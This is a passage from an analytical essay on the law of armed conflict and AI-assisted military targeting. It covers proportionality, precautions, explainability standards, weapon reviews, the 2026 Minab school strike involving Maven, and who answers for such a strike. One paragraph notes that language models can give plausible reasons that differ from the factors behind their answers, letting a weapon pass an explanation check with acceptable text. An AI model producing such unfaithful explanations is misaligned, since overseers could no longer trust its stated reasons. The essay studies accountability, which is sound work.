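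The treaty does not express doubt as a percentage. Sari and Evans explain that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances. A headquarters that chooses the time and place of a strike must be surer of its target than a patrol shooting its way out of an ambush. There is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The system's 96 per cent, even if it is accurate, therefore cannot by itself establish that an attacker is certain enough to strike. Confidence scores can also be badly misleading, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program showed.

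Proportionality prohibits an attack if the harm it may be expected to cause civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule therefore permits some civilian deaths, but it does not specify how many a given military advantage can justify. American forces used to require a more senior officer to approve any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, but that number did not determine whether the harm was excessive.

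Attackers must also take precautions. They have to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give an effective warning if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. These duties apply even to a proportionate attack. Even if four deaths would not be excessive, the commander should wait half an hour for the families to leave if the attack could still destroy the tank.

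"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a crew with a minute to act has to do less than a staff with an afternoon. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that an army should not be able to create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. In Estonia in 2025, British forces tried out a prototype targeting system called ASGARD, which was meant to let them attack a target within minutes of finding it, rather than hours or days. The time pressure is real if an enemy tank is about to fire, but if the only reason for haste is that the software has produced another fifty targets, the staff still have time to check the current one.

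### What the commander could have known

Lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. A well-known source for this approach is the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic.

In late 1944 Rendulic was retreating with his army from Finland into the far north of Norway. He expected Soviet forces to follow, so his troops removed the inhabitants and destroyed their houses to leave nothing a pursuer could use, but the pursuit never came. In 1948 the American tribunal at Nuremberg that tried him and other generals in the Hostages case accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight. It convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge because, as the situation appeared to him at the time, he could honestly have concluded that military necessity required the destruction.

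That ruling concerned the destruction of property and came almost thirty years before Protocol I. Lawyers now judge attacks in a similar way, but an honest belief is not enough. According to Sari and Evans, commanders must consider what they know and what they could reasonably have found out, and must take steps to check that their information is reliable.

Suppose the strike on the tank kills twenty people sheltering in the cellar of the flats. If the staff had checked recent images and asked nearby units, and nobody could have known people were in the cellar, the attack may still have been lawful. If a patrol had watched families go in an hour earlier and nobody asked the patrol, the commander probably broke the law, however good the system's record. A commander who bombs without making feasible checks has failed to take precautions, even if the strike kills no civilians.

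The duty to verify concerns the specific target and the information available about it, so a system's validated success rate across many past cases is only a limited legal defence. But that success rate is part of the available information. If tests had shown that the software found hidden civilians far more often than the staff did, a reasonable commander would want to use it, and ignoring its warning would be hard to defend.

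Rendulic's acquittal is also a poor guide for a commander who still has to decide. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, distinguishes applying the law during operations from applying it in court. The tribunal had to decide whether to punish Rendulic for a choice he had already made. The commander at the river still has an hour to make a better one, and liability for a wrong choice is a separate question.

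### Sullivan's case for explanations

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders cannot properly make these judgements unless they understand what a recommendation is based on.

Sullivan accepts that AI may be better than people at telling military targets from civilian ones. The distinction is harder to make when a civilian may have joined the fighting. According to the U.S. Navy's legal handbook, international law doesn't define direct participation in hostilities, so combatants must make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan doubts that commanders can make that determination if they don't know which facts the system relied on.

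On proportionality, Sullivan argues that software might estimate civilian deaths very accurately and still misjudge the military advantage, which changes with the course of the war and the commander's goals. Germany has said that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. If the system has already weighed the advantage against the deaths, a commander who cannot see how it did so loses control of the assessment. On precautions, Sullivan thinks it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information led the system to it and how the system weighed that information.

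Identifying the information a system used and explaining how the system weighed it are separate demands. Provenance records can meet the first, but the second is much harder to meet. Armies have always accepted some judgements whose reasoning they cannot inspect. An experienced analyst may recognise a tank under camouflage at once but struggle to say how. A commander can reasonably rely on that skill if the analyst has a good record and the image is recent.

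Sullivan's argument is stronger for a claim such as "this man is taking part in the fighting", because there are few reliable answers to test it against and the legal standard is itself unclear. A commander can check a report that the man carried ammunition to a gun position that morning and compare it with the law, but can't do either with a score of 87.

Sullivan predicts that rushing to adopt systems that nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe". The legal argument does not support so strong a prediction, because it shows that some judgements need reasons without showing that every opaque tool will fail.

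Explanations can also give false assurance that an attack is lawful. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that designers might let a weapon fire only if its explanation met certain criteria. This safeguard would be useful if the explanation were true, but language models often give plausible reasons that differ from the factors behind their answers. Such a weapon could pass the check by producing acceptable text.

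### Minimum standards for both

Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, of the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, have tried to work out how the law would balance performance against explainability. In their first paper on the subject, *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), they concluded that a state arguably could not use fully opaque weapons and still meet all its obligations. The paper covers physical weapon systems and excludes software that only supports decisions, so its conclusion does not apply directly to the brigade's system.

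They argue that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Their reason is that Protocol I prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, so an attacker must be able to form an expectation of the harm. The commander therefore needs to anticipate how a weapon will behave in rain, on a crowded street or when the enemy tries to deceive it. They accept that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that one malfunction does not make a weapon illegal.

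Kwik and van Engers argue that commanders need only a reasonable understanding of how a system will work in the situation at hand, since tracing an algorithm's calculations would be unrealistic when lives are at stake. They cite a suggestion that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough. Developers and testers should look for weaknesses earlier and pass on what they find as instructions, which did not happen with the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft.

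The conclusion is therefore less strict than it sounds, because users can gain some of the understanding that Kwik and van Engers require by changing a black box's inputs, watching its outputs and learning where it fails, even without a mechanistic explanation. Their objection applies fully only to a system whose users can learn almost nothing about its behaviour. But the Go experiments also show how hard it is to predict what a system will do when an enemy is looking for its weaknesses.

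Being able to explain how a weapon works does not make an inaccurate weapon lawful, either. Kwik and van Engers describe the Yugoslav tribunal's ruling on the M-87 Orkan, a rocket fired at Zagreb in the 1990s. The tribunal regarded the rocket as indiscriminate because it could not hit specific targets in the city. Engineers could presumably explain how it flew, but that did not make it more accurate.

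In *Performance or Explainability* (2023), Kwik and van Engers turned the argument into a guideline based on four tenets. The law sets minimum levels for performance and explainability, and once a system meets both, decision-makers should prioritise performance. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre in The Hague, reports that the principles behind the guideline include the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians. Both principles make performance important, because a less reliable weapon makes more errors.

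In symbols, with P for performance and X for explainability, the guideline is

choose the highest P, provided that P ≥ the legal minimum for P and X ≥ the legal minimum for X

Suppose a military had to choose between four programs that recognise tanks, and the law required at least 90 per cent accuracy and enough information for an officer to check the image behind each result.

| Program | Accuracy in tests | What an officer can see | Meets both minimums? |
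|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | Only the label "tank" | No |
| B | 94% | The image, its date and the suspected tank | Yes |
| C | 92% | The same, plus a readable list of rules | Yes |
| D | 85% | Every step of the calculation | No |

The army should choose B. A is the most accurate, but the guideline rules it out. B is more accurate than C, and C's fuller explanation is not a reason to prefer it because B's explanation already meets the minimum.

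Kwik and van Engers disagree here with London, who would allow a well-tested black box without requiring an explanation. Choosing B over A means accepting six errors in every 100 results instead of three. If officers used B's images to catch half of its errors, and rejected none of its correct results, only three errors would remain, the same as with A. If they caught none, the legal minimum for explainability would lead to three extra errors per 100, some of which could be fatal.

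The guideline is sensible, but most of the dispute will recur when someone has to set the minimums, because explainability has no unit of measurement as accuracy does. Many black-box systems will pass if the minimum explanation is a dated image, but few will if it is a faithful account of how a network reached its output.

Accuracy and explainability may also conflict less often than the example suggests. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which is not about war, supports Rudin's view that explainable models often perform about as well as opaque ones. It adds that developers can often disclose useful information even about models they cannot explain. An army should therefore check whether it could add B's images to program A before deciding that it has to give up accuracy.

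### Can test results take the place of an explanation?

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, raises the possibility that a system may have given acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer. For example, a tank detector might have learned to recognise churned mud because most tanks in its training photographs stood in fields. It would do well on similar photographs but might miss a tank on tarmac or mistake a muddy tractor for a tank.

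Better testing can reveal some of these errors without an explanation. For example, testers could show the detector tanks on tarmac and tractors in mud. But they would first have to suspect that mud matters, and an explanation can help them decide what to test. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of everything that could make a system go wrong, from hacking to misunderstanding the task. Kwik and van Engers cite computer scientists who say that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail. If they are right, no review can fully meet Boothby's standard, and an army has to decide how much remaining uncertainty it will accept.

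Boothby suggests that states treat trust as a matter of degree and set thresholds that depend on a system's purpose and the consequences of failure. On a scale from zero to ten, most uses connected with force would need a high or very high score. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten.

The threshold rule for acting on advice follows the same pattern. If wrongly bombing a building would be 19 times as bad as wrongly sparing it, the required confidence is 95 per cent. A score of ten on Boothby's scale would mean certainty, which no number of tests can provide. The scale therefore effectively bans relying on test results alone for nuclear weapons.

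The legal duties still apply after a system passes its threshold. If the tank detector is right 99 per cent of the time and a drone already overhead could confirm the result in a minute, the commander should normally use the drone. The threshold also depends on the setting. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, examines the claim that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from fighters by considering the use of such a system in a desert. A crude detector might be acceptable with no civilians for miles, but it would not be acceptable beside the flats.

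Boothby considers the reply that people make mistakes too, and suggests that others can identify, understand and learn from a human error, which may be impossible with AI. The contrast is less sharp than that, because investigators reconstructed the Vincennes disaster mainly from recorded data, and people often misreport their own reasons. Researchers also found and partly repaired KataGo's weakness without fully understanding its cause. Still, an officer can often correct a mistake the same day they learn of it, while retraining a model may take weeks.

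### Reviews before a weapon enters service

Much of the testing of a system should happen long before a commander sees it. Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

Boothby says that commanders may assume that the systems their state issues to them are lawful to use within the limits in the accompanying instructions. This assumption is reasonable because a brigade cannot repeat years of testing, and it resembles Simpson's argument that responsibility moves to the institutions that authorise a system. Sari and Evans also accept that commanders may rely on the work of developers, testers and reviewers, but say that the commander must consider other reasonably available information before each attack.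 Approval of the tank detector therefore allows the commander to use it, but does not establish that the object beside the flats is a tank.

A review also covers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. Boothby says that tests should reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform. If the brigade starts using a tank detector to look for lorries, or feeds it images from a different sensor, it needs new legal advice. Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because its behaviour may change afterwards.

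It is unclear whether purely advisory software needs an Article 36 review. Boothby discusses reviews of weapons and decision-support systems together. Sari and Evans argue that software that only informs a commander is neither a means nor a method of attack, much as a computer used to prepare briefing slides is not. They would class it as a method of attack if its target nominations went to the strike forces with no decision in between. This leaves a gap, because a staff that approves every nomination after a glance formally makes a decision but adds almost nothing to it. An army would be wise to review such software whether or not Article 36 applies.

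### One strike, judgement by judgement

Sari and Evans distinguish factual determinations, such as whether civilians are present, from legal ones, such as whether a target is liable to attack. This distinction shows where a good record helps in the case of the tank beside the flats.

| Judgement | What tested software could supply | What the staff still need |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a tank? | A label with a known error rate | A check for decoys and wrecks |
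| Is it still there? | The latest sighting | The time and source of that sighting |
| How many civilians might die? | An estimate with a range | Reports the software lacks |
| What would destroying it achieve? | A simulation of its effect | The commander's plan and goals |
| Is there a less harmful way? | A list of alternatives | A choice among them |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Comparisons with earlier decisions | A reasoned judgement |

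A black box is best suited to a question like "Is this a tank?", because tanks look fairly similar from one war to the next and staff can check the image themselves. But a correct label is not always enough. If the tank is a burnt-out wreck, bombing it achieves nothing, so any civilian death the commander expects would be excessive.

Software can also estimate how many people a strike would kill. Developers can compare its estimates with what investigators find after strikes, although investigators' counts are uncertain because bodies may be under rubble and families may have fled. Sari and Evans accept that a commander may delegate this narrower task and personally make the rest of the proportionality assessment, provided that the estimate is reliable enough and the commander also considers other information.

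Whether four deaths would be excessive is a different kind of question. Suppose a program scores the military advantage at 10 points and recommends a strike whenever

advantage > w × expected civilian deaths

where w is the weight its developers gave to each death. With four expected deaths, it will recommend the strike for any w below 2.5. The recommendation therefore tells the commander almost nothing about the weight. A program with w = 2 would stop recommending the strike at five deaths, while one with w = 0.1 would continue to recommend it at 99. Today they give the same advice.

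The developers could disclose w without explaining the network, and they should. But no fixed weight could replace the commander's judgement, because the advantage depends on the plan. Destroying the tank may matter a great deal if it is the only thing preventing the brigade from crossing, but it may hardly matter if the commander has just decided to cross ten miles upstream.

An army could test a program's proportionality advice against the decisions of experienced officers. If the program agreed with them in 95 per cent of cases, it would be useful for flagging strikes that most officers would refuse. That agreement would not show that the officers were right, and agreement on easy cases could hide poor advice on hard ones.

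Unless commanders have reason for absolute confidence in a system's proportionality assessment, Sari and Evans would require them to understand, review and accept the exact factual and legal reasoning behind it. That may be impossible with a large neural network. A commander can avoid the problem by using the program's verdict only as a reason to make a fresh assessment, based on its estimate of deaths and the brigade's own goals. The commander then has reasons that justify the strike, regardless of how the system reached its verdict.

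To take precautions, a commander needs to know how the recommended strike compares with the alternatives. If the screen shows only that strike, the commander cannot tell whether a smaller bomb, a later hour or a different tank would also work. Showing the next five options, with the expected deaths for each, would help far more than a diagram of the network.

### Would provenance be enough?

For the factual questions, a record of where the system's information came from often gives the commander what the law requires. If the record shows that a drone photographed the tank 50 minutes ago, and that the estimate of four deaths comes from a census taken before the war, the commander knows to ask for a new photograph and find out how many people still live in the flats. A staff would treat a human scout's report the same way, and none of the rules would require them to explain how the scout's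 vision works.

Human Rights Watch lists several kinds of opacity. One is technical, where people cannot read a system's reasoning. Others arise because users don't know what data went into the system, companies or governments keep information secret, or nobody wrote the documentation or trained the staff. An army can remedy much of this without progress in explaining neural networks. For example, if a badly designed screen keeps a commander from seeing the date of an image, a better screen could solve the resulting legal problem.

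Provenance helps much less when the doubt is about the inference itself. If a program marks a man as a fighter because of whom he phones, the record may list every call and its date. The calls may all be genuine, and he may still be a civilian whose brother is a fighter. To remove that doubt, staff would need other evidence, such as a reliable sighting of him with a weapon at a firing position, or a well-founded account of why this pattern of calls indicates a fighter and not a relative. Without either, the rule on doubt favours not attacking him.

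A long list of sources can also be useless. If a recommendation draws on 8,000 reports, nobody will read them all in an hour, so the system would have to show which few changed its answer.

Sari and Evans appear to want more than provenance. They say that operators who don't know what factors a system considered, or how much weight it gave them, cannot reassure themselves that it has judged a person's status lawfully. They write that a commander who attacks without enough reassurance is doing "no better than flipping a coin". That comparison is too strong for a detector that has been right in 96 per cent of relevant tests, since a coin would be right half the time. It is fair for a system whose record comes from another task or another war, because the commander has no good estimate of how often it is right.

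Provenance and validated reliability could therefore be enough to verify the tank. A judgement about what a person is doing will often also need justifying reasons, and a judgement about excessive harm always will. The rules do not clearly require a mechanistic explanation in any of these cases, although one might help a reviewer decide whether to trust the reliability figures.

### What states have put into policy

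Government policies mostly call for understanding and good records, but don't specify how much explanation is needed. The U.S. Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, according to HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025). Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and auditable. An army could satisfy much of this with provenance records and careful documentation, without explaining individual recommendations.

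NATO's first AI strategy, in 2021, went further. It made "Explainability and Traceability" a principle and called for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan sees a retreat from explainability since then. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 does not mention it and asks only for transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 recommitted to the original principles but set no goals for making AI explainable. Sullivan suggests that the reasons may be the rush to develop generative AI and a belief that opaque models perform better.

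Britain's rules are more specific about who needs to understand what. The Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles include understanding and reliability. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires teams to identify every group that deals with a system and work out how much each needs to understand. This fits Wood's view that engineers and operators need different things.

Sari and Evans complain that the directive spends almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. The ministry says its ethical principles do not replace its legal obligations. Companies have no duty to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict, so they may build systems that British forces cannot lawfully use. Sari and Evans want the ministry to decide what the law requires and tell companies while they are still designing the software.

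*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapon systems. That commitment does not specify how much those humans must be told. At United Nations discussions in June 2026, Human Rights Watch urged states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards were in place, including requirements for explainability and traceability in all such systems. The same month, Kwik presented a toolkit in Brussels that lists legally relevant factors for developers, reviewers, commanders and operators, including the presence of civilians and the design of the screen.

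## Who answers for a strike that cannot be explained

A promise that humans will stay responsible for the use of weapons does not settle who will answer for a mistake, or to whom. An army can dismiss an officer who has committed no crime, and a state can owe compensation for a strike even if no court could convict anyone. An American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, has raised all of these possibilities. American forces were using AI to help find targets at the time, but the best-supported explanation for the strike is that nobody had updated a file.

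### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during classes. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to a report in Egypt Independent.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the school and the rest of the base in 2016 (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along about 325 metres. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, notes that several of the impacts were in the middle of buildings.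 This suggests that American forces aimed at the school rather than hitting it by missing another target.

President Trump blamed Iran for the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) reported evidence that a Tomahawk missile had hit the area, and the United States is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks. The same day, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The investigators did not yet understand how the outdated data had reached those officers.

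In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three sources who told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. An official quoted in the Egypt Independent report said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The inquiry's findings had reached Central Command in April, but as of June the government had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

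### What is known about AI's part

American officials confirmed that AI had processed intelligence and helped analysts identify possible targets during the operation, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). The main system was the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. The inquiry examined whether AI was to blame for the mistake. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

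In March, the legal researcher Marta Bo thought AI was unlikely to have been the main cause of the strike on the Minab school (*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Asser Institute, 2026). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site.

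Even if Maven did recommend the site, the public evidence does not show how it arrived at that recommendation. The software may have passed on the Defense Intelligence Agency's old entry, in which case there is no opaque reasoning to explain. It may have moved that entry up the list. Or it may have classified the building as military by itself, from images or other data, which would be a very different kind of failure. It is also not known whether officers would have chosen the same building without the software.

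Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it made things worse by turning that intelligence into decisions faster and leaving fewer chances to verify it. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But planners can prepare target files long before a war, and the wall beside the school had stood for more than nine years, so haste on the first day cannot explain why nobody had corrected the file by then.

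### Four kinds of answerability

| Kind | What somebody must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility within the force | The failure happened under the commander's authority | Reprimand or loss of command |
| The commander's own criminal liability | The commander committed a crime with the required state of mind | Criminal punishment |
| Superior responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Criminal punishment |
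| State responsibility | The state's forces broke an international obligation | Compensation and other reparation |

An unexplained recommendation makes little difference to command responsibility. American commanders answer for everything their command does, so an army can remove a commander without proving what that person was thinking, let alone how the software worked. The usual obstacle is the army's reluctance to do so. After American forces attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military imposed what Kumar calls minimal disciplinary measures. An army can also be too harsh, by dismissing an officer who made every required check and could not have known that the file was wrong.

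### Proving a crime

A commander's own criminal liability depends on state of mind. Failing to take feasible precautions breaks the law of armed conflict, but it is not automatically a war crime. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law, a war crime must be wilful, meaning intentional or reckless. A reckless attacker knows of a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians and takes it anyway. The Yugoslav tribunal applied this standard in 2003, but not all lawyers accept it. The U.S. military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge.

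The choice of standard could decide the Minab case. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the building without verifying what it was. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an Antiwar.com article, quotes the mission's view that the failure went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction needs, and a conviction also requires evidence about a particular person. The lawyer Gabor Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

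A black-box recommendation can make intent harder to prove because the attacker can claim an honest mistake. An officer who believed a system that identified a school as a barracks did not mean to attack a school. Recklessness is easier to prove because it depends on the risks the officer knew about. If someone warned a commander that a target file was ten years old, and the commander attacked without a new photograph, a prosecutor could use the warning as evidence without knowing anything about the software.

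A measured success rate can help either side at trial. Suppose a system is right about 95 buildings in 100 and the army has told the commander this. The defence can say that the commander had good reason to believe the recommendation. The prosecution can say that the commander knew the system would be wrong about one building in 20 and skipped a ten-minute check. The prosecution's case would be much weaker if the army had never told the commander about the system's errors, but an army should not be able to protect its officers by keeping them ignorant.

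A lesser offence may be more realistic. The American military's criminal code contains no specific war crimes, and offences such as murder fit mistaken strikes badly. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), an academic blog, points to Article 92 of the code, under which a prosecutor would need to show only that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. Somebody would still have to establish whose job it was to check the age of the file.

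### Why superior responsibility does not cover a machine's error

Lawyers often use "command responsibility" as another name for superior responsibility, a criminal doctrine about crimes committed by other people. That name makes it easy to confuse the doctrine with any duty a commander may have to answer for a faulty machine.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control, if the crimes result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crime or about to do so. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

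Software cannot satisfy the first condition, because it has no criminal intent and is not a member of the forces. The operator who followed its recommendation may not either. If the operator honestly believed that the target was military, there may be no crime by a subordinate, and a superior cannot be guilty of failing to prevent a crime that nobody committed. The superior could still be guilty in their own right, for example for ordering strikes with a system they knew could not tell schools from barracks.

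A commander who should have known that a lieutenant was about to shoot prisoners can be convicted, even without actual knowledge. The same commander probably could not be convicted, at least under the Rome Statute, if they should have known that a program was about to label a school as a barracks, because carelessness about a machine is not intent to attack civilians. The difference makes some sense, since the lieutenant's crime involves a guilty mind and the machine's error does not. But replacing people's judgement with software can therefore remove criminal liability that would otherwise have existed.

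Some lawyers want to adapt the law. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes Paola Gaeta's proposal to treat an autonomous weapon as an "unwitting intermediary" through which a person commits a crime. This would help against someone who deliberately used a weapon to kill civilians and then blamed the weapon, but it wouldn't cover an honest mistake, because the person would still need a guilty mind. *Command Responsibility* (2021) instead uses the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for what meaningful human control of weapons should involve. This is more promising, since an army can require commanders to know a system's faults and act on them without treating the system as a soldier.

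Superior responsibility could apply at Minab if officers committed a crime by recklessly ignoring warnings and their superiors failed to stop or punish them. No public evidence establishes all of this. A trial at the International Criminal Court is also unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, under a rule that dates from 1907. Establishing that responsibility does not require proof that any individual meant to break the law, so the use of a black box is not the obstacle it can be in a criminal trial. The United States could not avoid responsibility by showing that Maven, rather than an officer, had made the mistake.

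Someone has to show that the attacking forces broke a rule. If the rule is the duty to take feasible precautions, the dispute will be about what the attackers could have checked. The evidence on Minab is unusually strong because the school had a website and the wall was visible from space. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based experts in international law concluded in April that the strike probably broke the law.

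Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should then be criminally liable. Crootof would instead hold the state responsible, much as a company may have to pay for the harm its products cause. This seems fairer than looking for an officer to convict, and victims would not have to wait for a conviction. However, a rich state might treat compensation as a running cost. Payments also mean less without an admission of wrongdoing. Kumar notes that the United States often pays without admitting wrongdoing, while the law requires full reparation, including rehabilitation for victims.

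Families also have difficulty getting evidence. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* argues that no legal mechanism lets them force the United States to disclose the target data, any AI recommendation or the names of those who approved the strike. This secrecy would be just as great an obstacle even if the software were fully transparent to its users.

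### What an inquiry would need

Bo warns that the black-box problem could seriously hamper efforts to find out what went wrong and hold anyone accountable. How far it does so depends on where the error entered. Most of what an inquiry into Minab would need to know is a matter of records:

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why was the building on the list? | The target file, with the date and source of each entry |
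| Did Maven add it or pass it on? | A log of the data going in and the recommendations coming out |
| Did anyone know the data were old? | Warnings, messages and what the screen displayed |
| What did each officer check? | A note of the evidence examined, not just an approval |
| Would a current image have changed the recommendation? | A preserved copy of the software to run again |

The last record would let investigators replace the old entry with a photograph from February 2026, run the same version of the software and see whether it still recommended the school. If the recommendation disappeared, they would have found the cause without tracing the system's internal calculations. Besides ordinary logs, they would need the exact version of the model, because developers replace models every few months. They would also have to run it many times, because a language model can give different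 answers to the same question.

A mechanistic explanation would become more important if the software had received a current image and still classified the school as a barracks. Even then, investigators could alter the image, for instance by removing the wall or the sports field, to see what caused the mistake. They would have to look inside the system only if such tests failed or they suspected tampering.

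Bo says that targeting platforms of this kind have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. If the operators had switched those functions off or clicked past them, a record would show a human failure that an explanation of the software would leave out. Bo also suggests audit trails based on blockchain, which would make the log hard to alter after a disaster. Entries could still be false from the start, for example if an officer typed "image checked" without opening the image.

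### Are a name, a tested system and a full record enough?

Those who think accountability requires reasons can argue that answering for a decision means giving an account of it, and that someone who can only report what a screen displayed has not given one. On the opposing view, to be accountable an army needs a named person who authorised the strike, evidence that the system was fit for the task and a complete record. A record can also correct an honest but mistaken account, as the recordings from the Vincennes did.

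Knowing who approved a strike is of little use on its own. Petraeus may be right that a human made the final decision at Minab, but the families cannot tell from that whether this person had seen a recent image or had any reason to doubt the file. If an army can meet its obligations by naming someone responsible for each strike, it may choose someone to take the blame.

The requirement for a tested system is also demanding, because an army that wants to rely on testing instead of reasons has to produce the tests. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not show that Maven made targeting worse, since it could have other causes, such as a larger bombing campaign.

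Suppose a strike hits a school, and an inquiry asks the officer who approved it to explain why. The officer might answer, "The file listed the building as part of the base." That reason is false, but investigators can find out who wrote the entry and why it was never corrected. The officer might instead answer, "The system is right 95 times in 100." That may be true, but it applies equally to every building on the list and doesn't identify an error about the school that investigators could correct.

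The argument for requiring reasons is therefore right about the officer but sets too strict a standard for the software. An officer who approves a planned strike should be able to state why the target appeared lawful and what they checked. The officer can give that account, and others can test it against a full record, without knowing how a network weighed its inputs.

### Moving the blame to institutions

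The philosopher Simpson would move responsibility for following an authorised system from the commander to the institutions behind it. This is clearly fair in some cases. If an intelligence agency marks a target as "verified last week" when nobody has looked at it for ten years, the agency deserves more of the blame than an officer who had no reason to doubt the date.

An institution can involve so many people in a strike that none of them answers for it. Suppose four offices each review a target file, and each catches 80 per cent of outdated entries. If they work independently, about 1 outdated entry in 600 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will get past all four. If the last three simply trust the first, 1 in 5 will. In both cases the file carries four approvals, and after a disaster each office can blame the other three. Software can become a fifth such office, especially if people assume it has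 checked the date of each entry.

Institutional responsibility can work if a particular office has a specific duty, such as re-examining every target file once a year, and its head answers for failures. Somebody outside that office must also be able to see the results and impose penalties. The American inquiry partly meets this standard, because the general who led it was outside the chain of command of those involved. But if an army investigates itself and withholds the findings, the public cannot tell whether anyone has been held responsible.

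Responsibility can also move up to named politicians. Kumar cites a ProPublica investigation that found Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled 90 per cent of the teams set up to reduce civilian harm, and argues that a breakdown in such safeguards could be further evidence of recklessness. The cuts may have made it less likely that someone would catch the mistake, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The school had been separate from the base since 2016, and the previous administration's efforts to reduce civilian harm had not corrected the file either.

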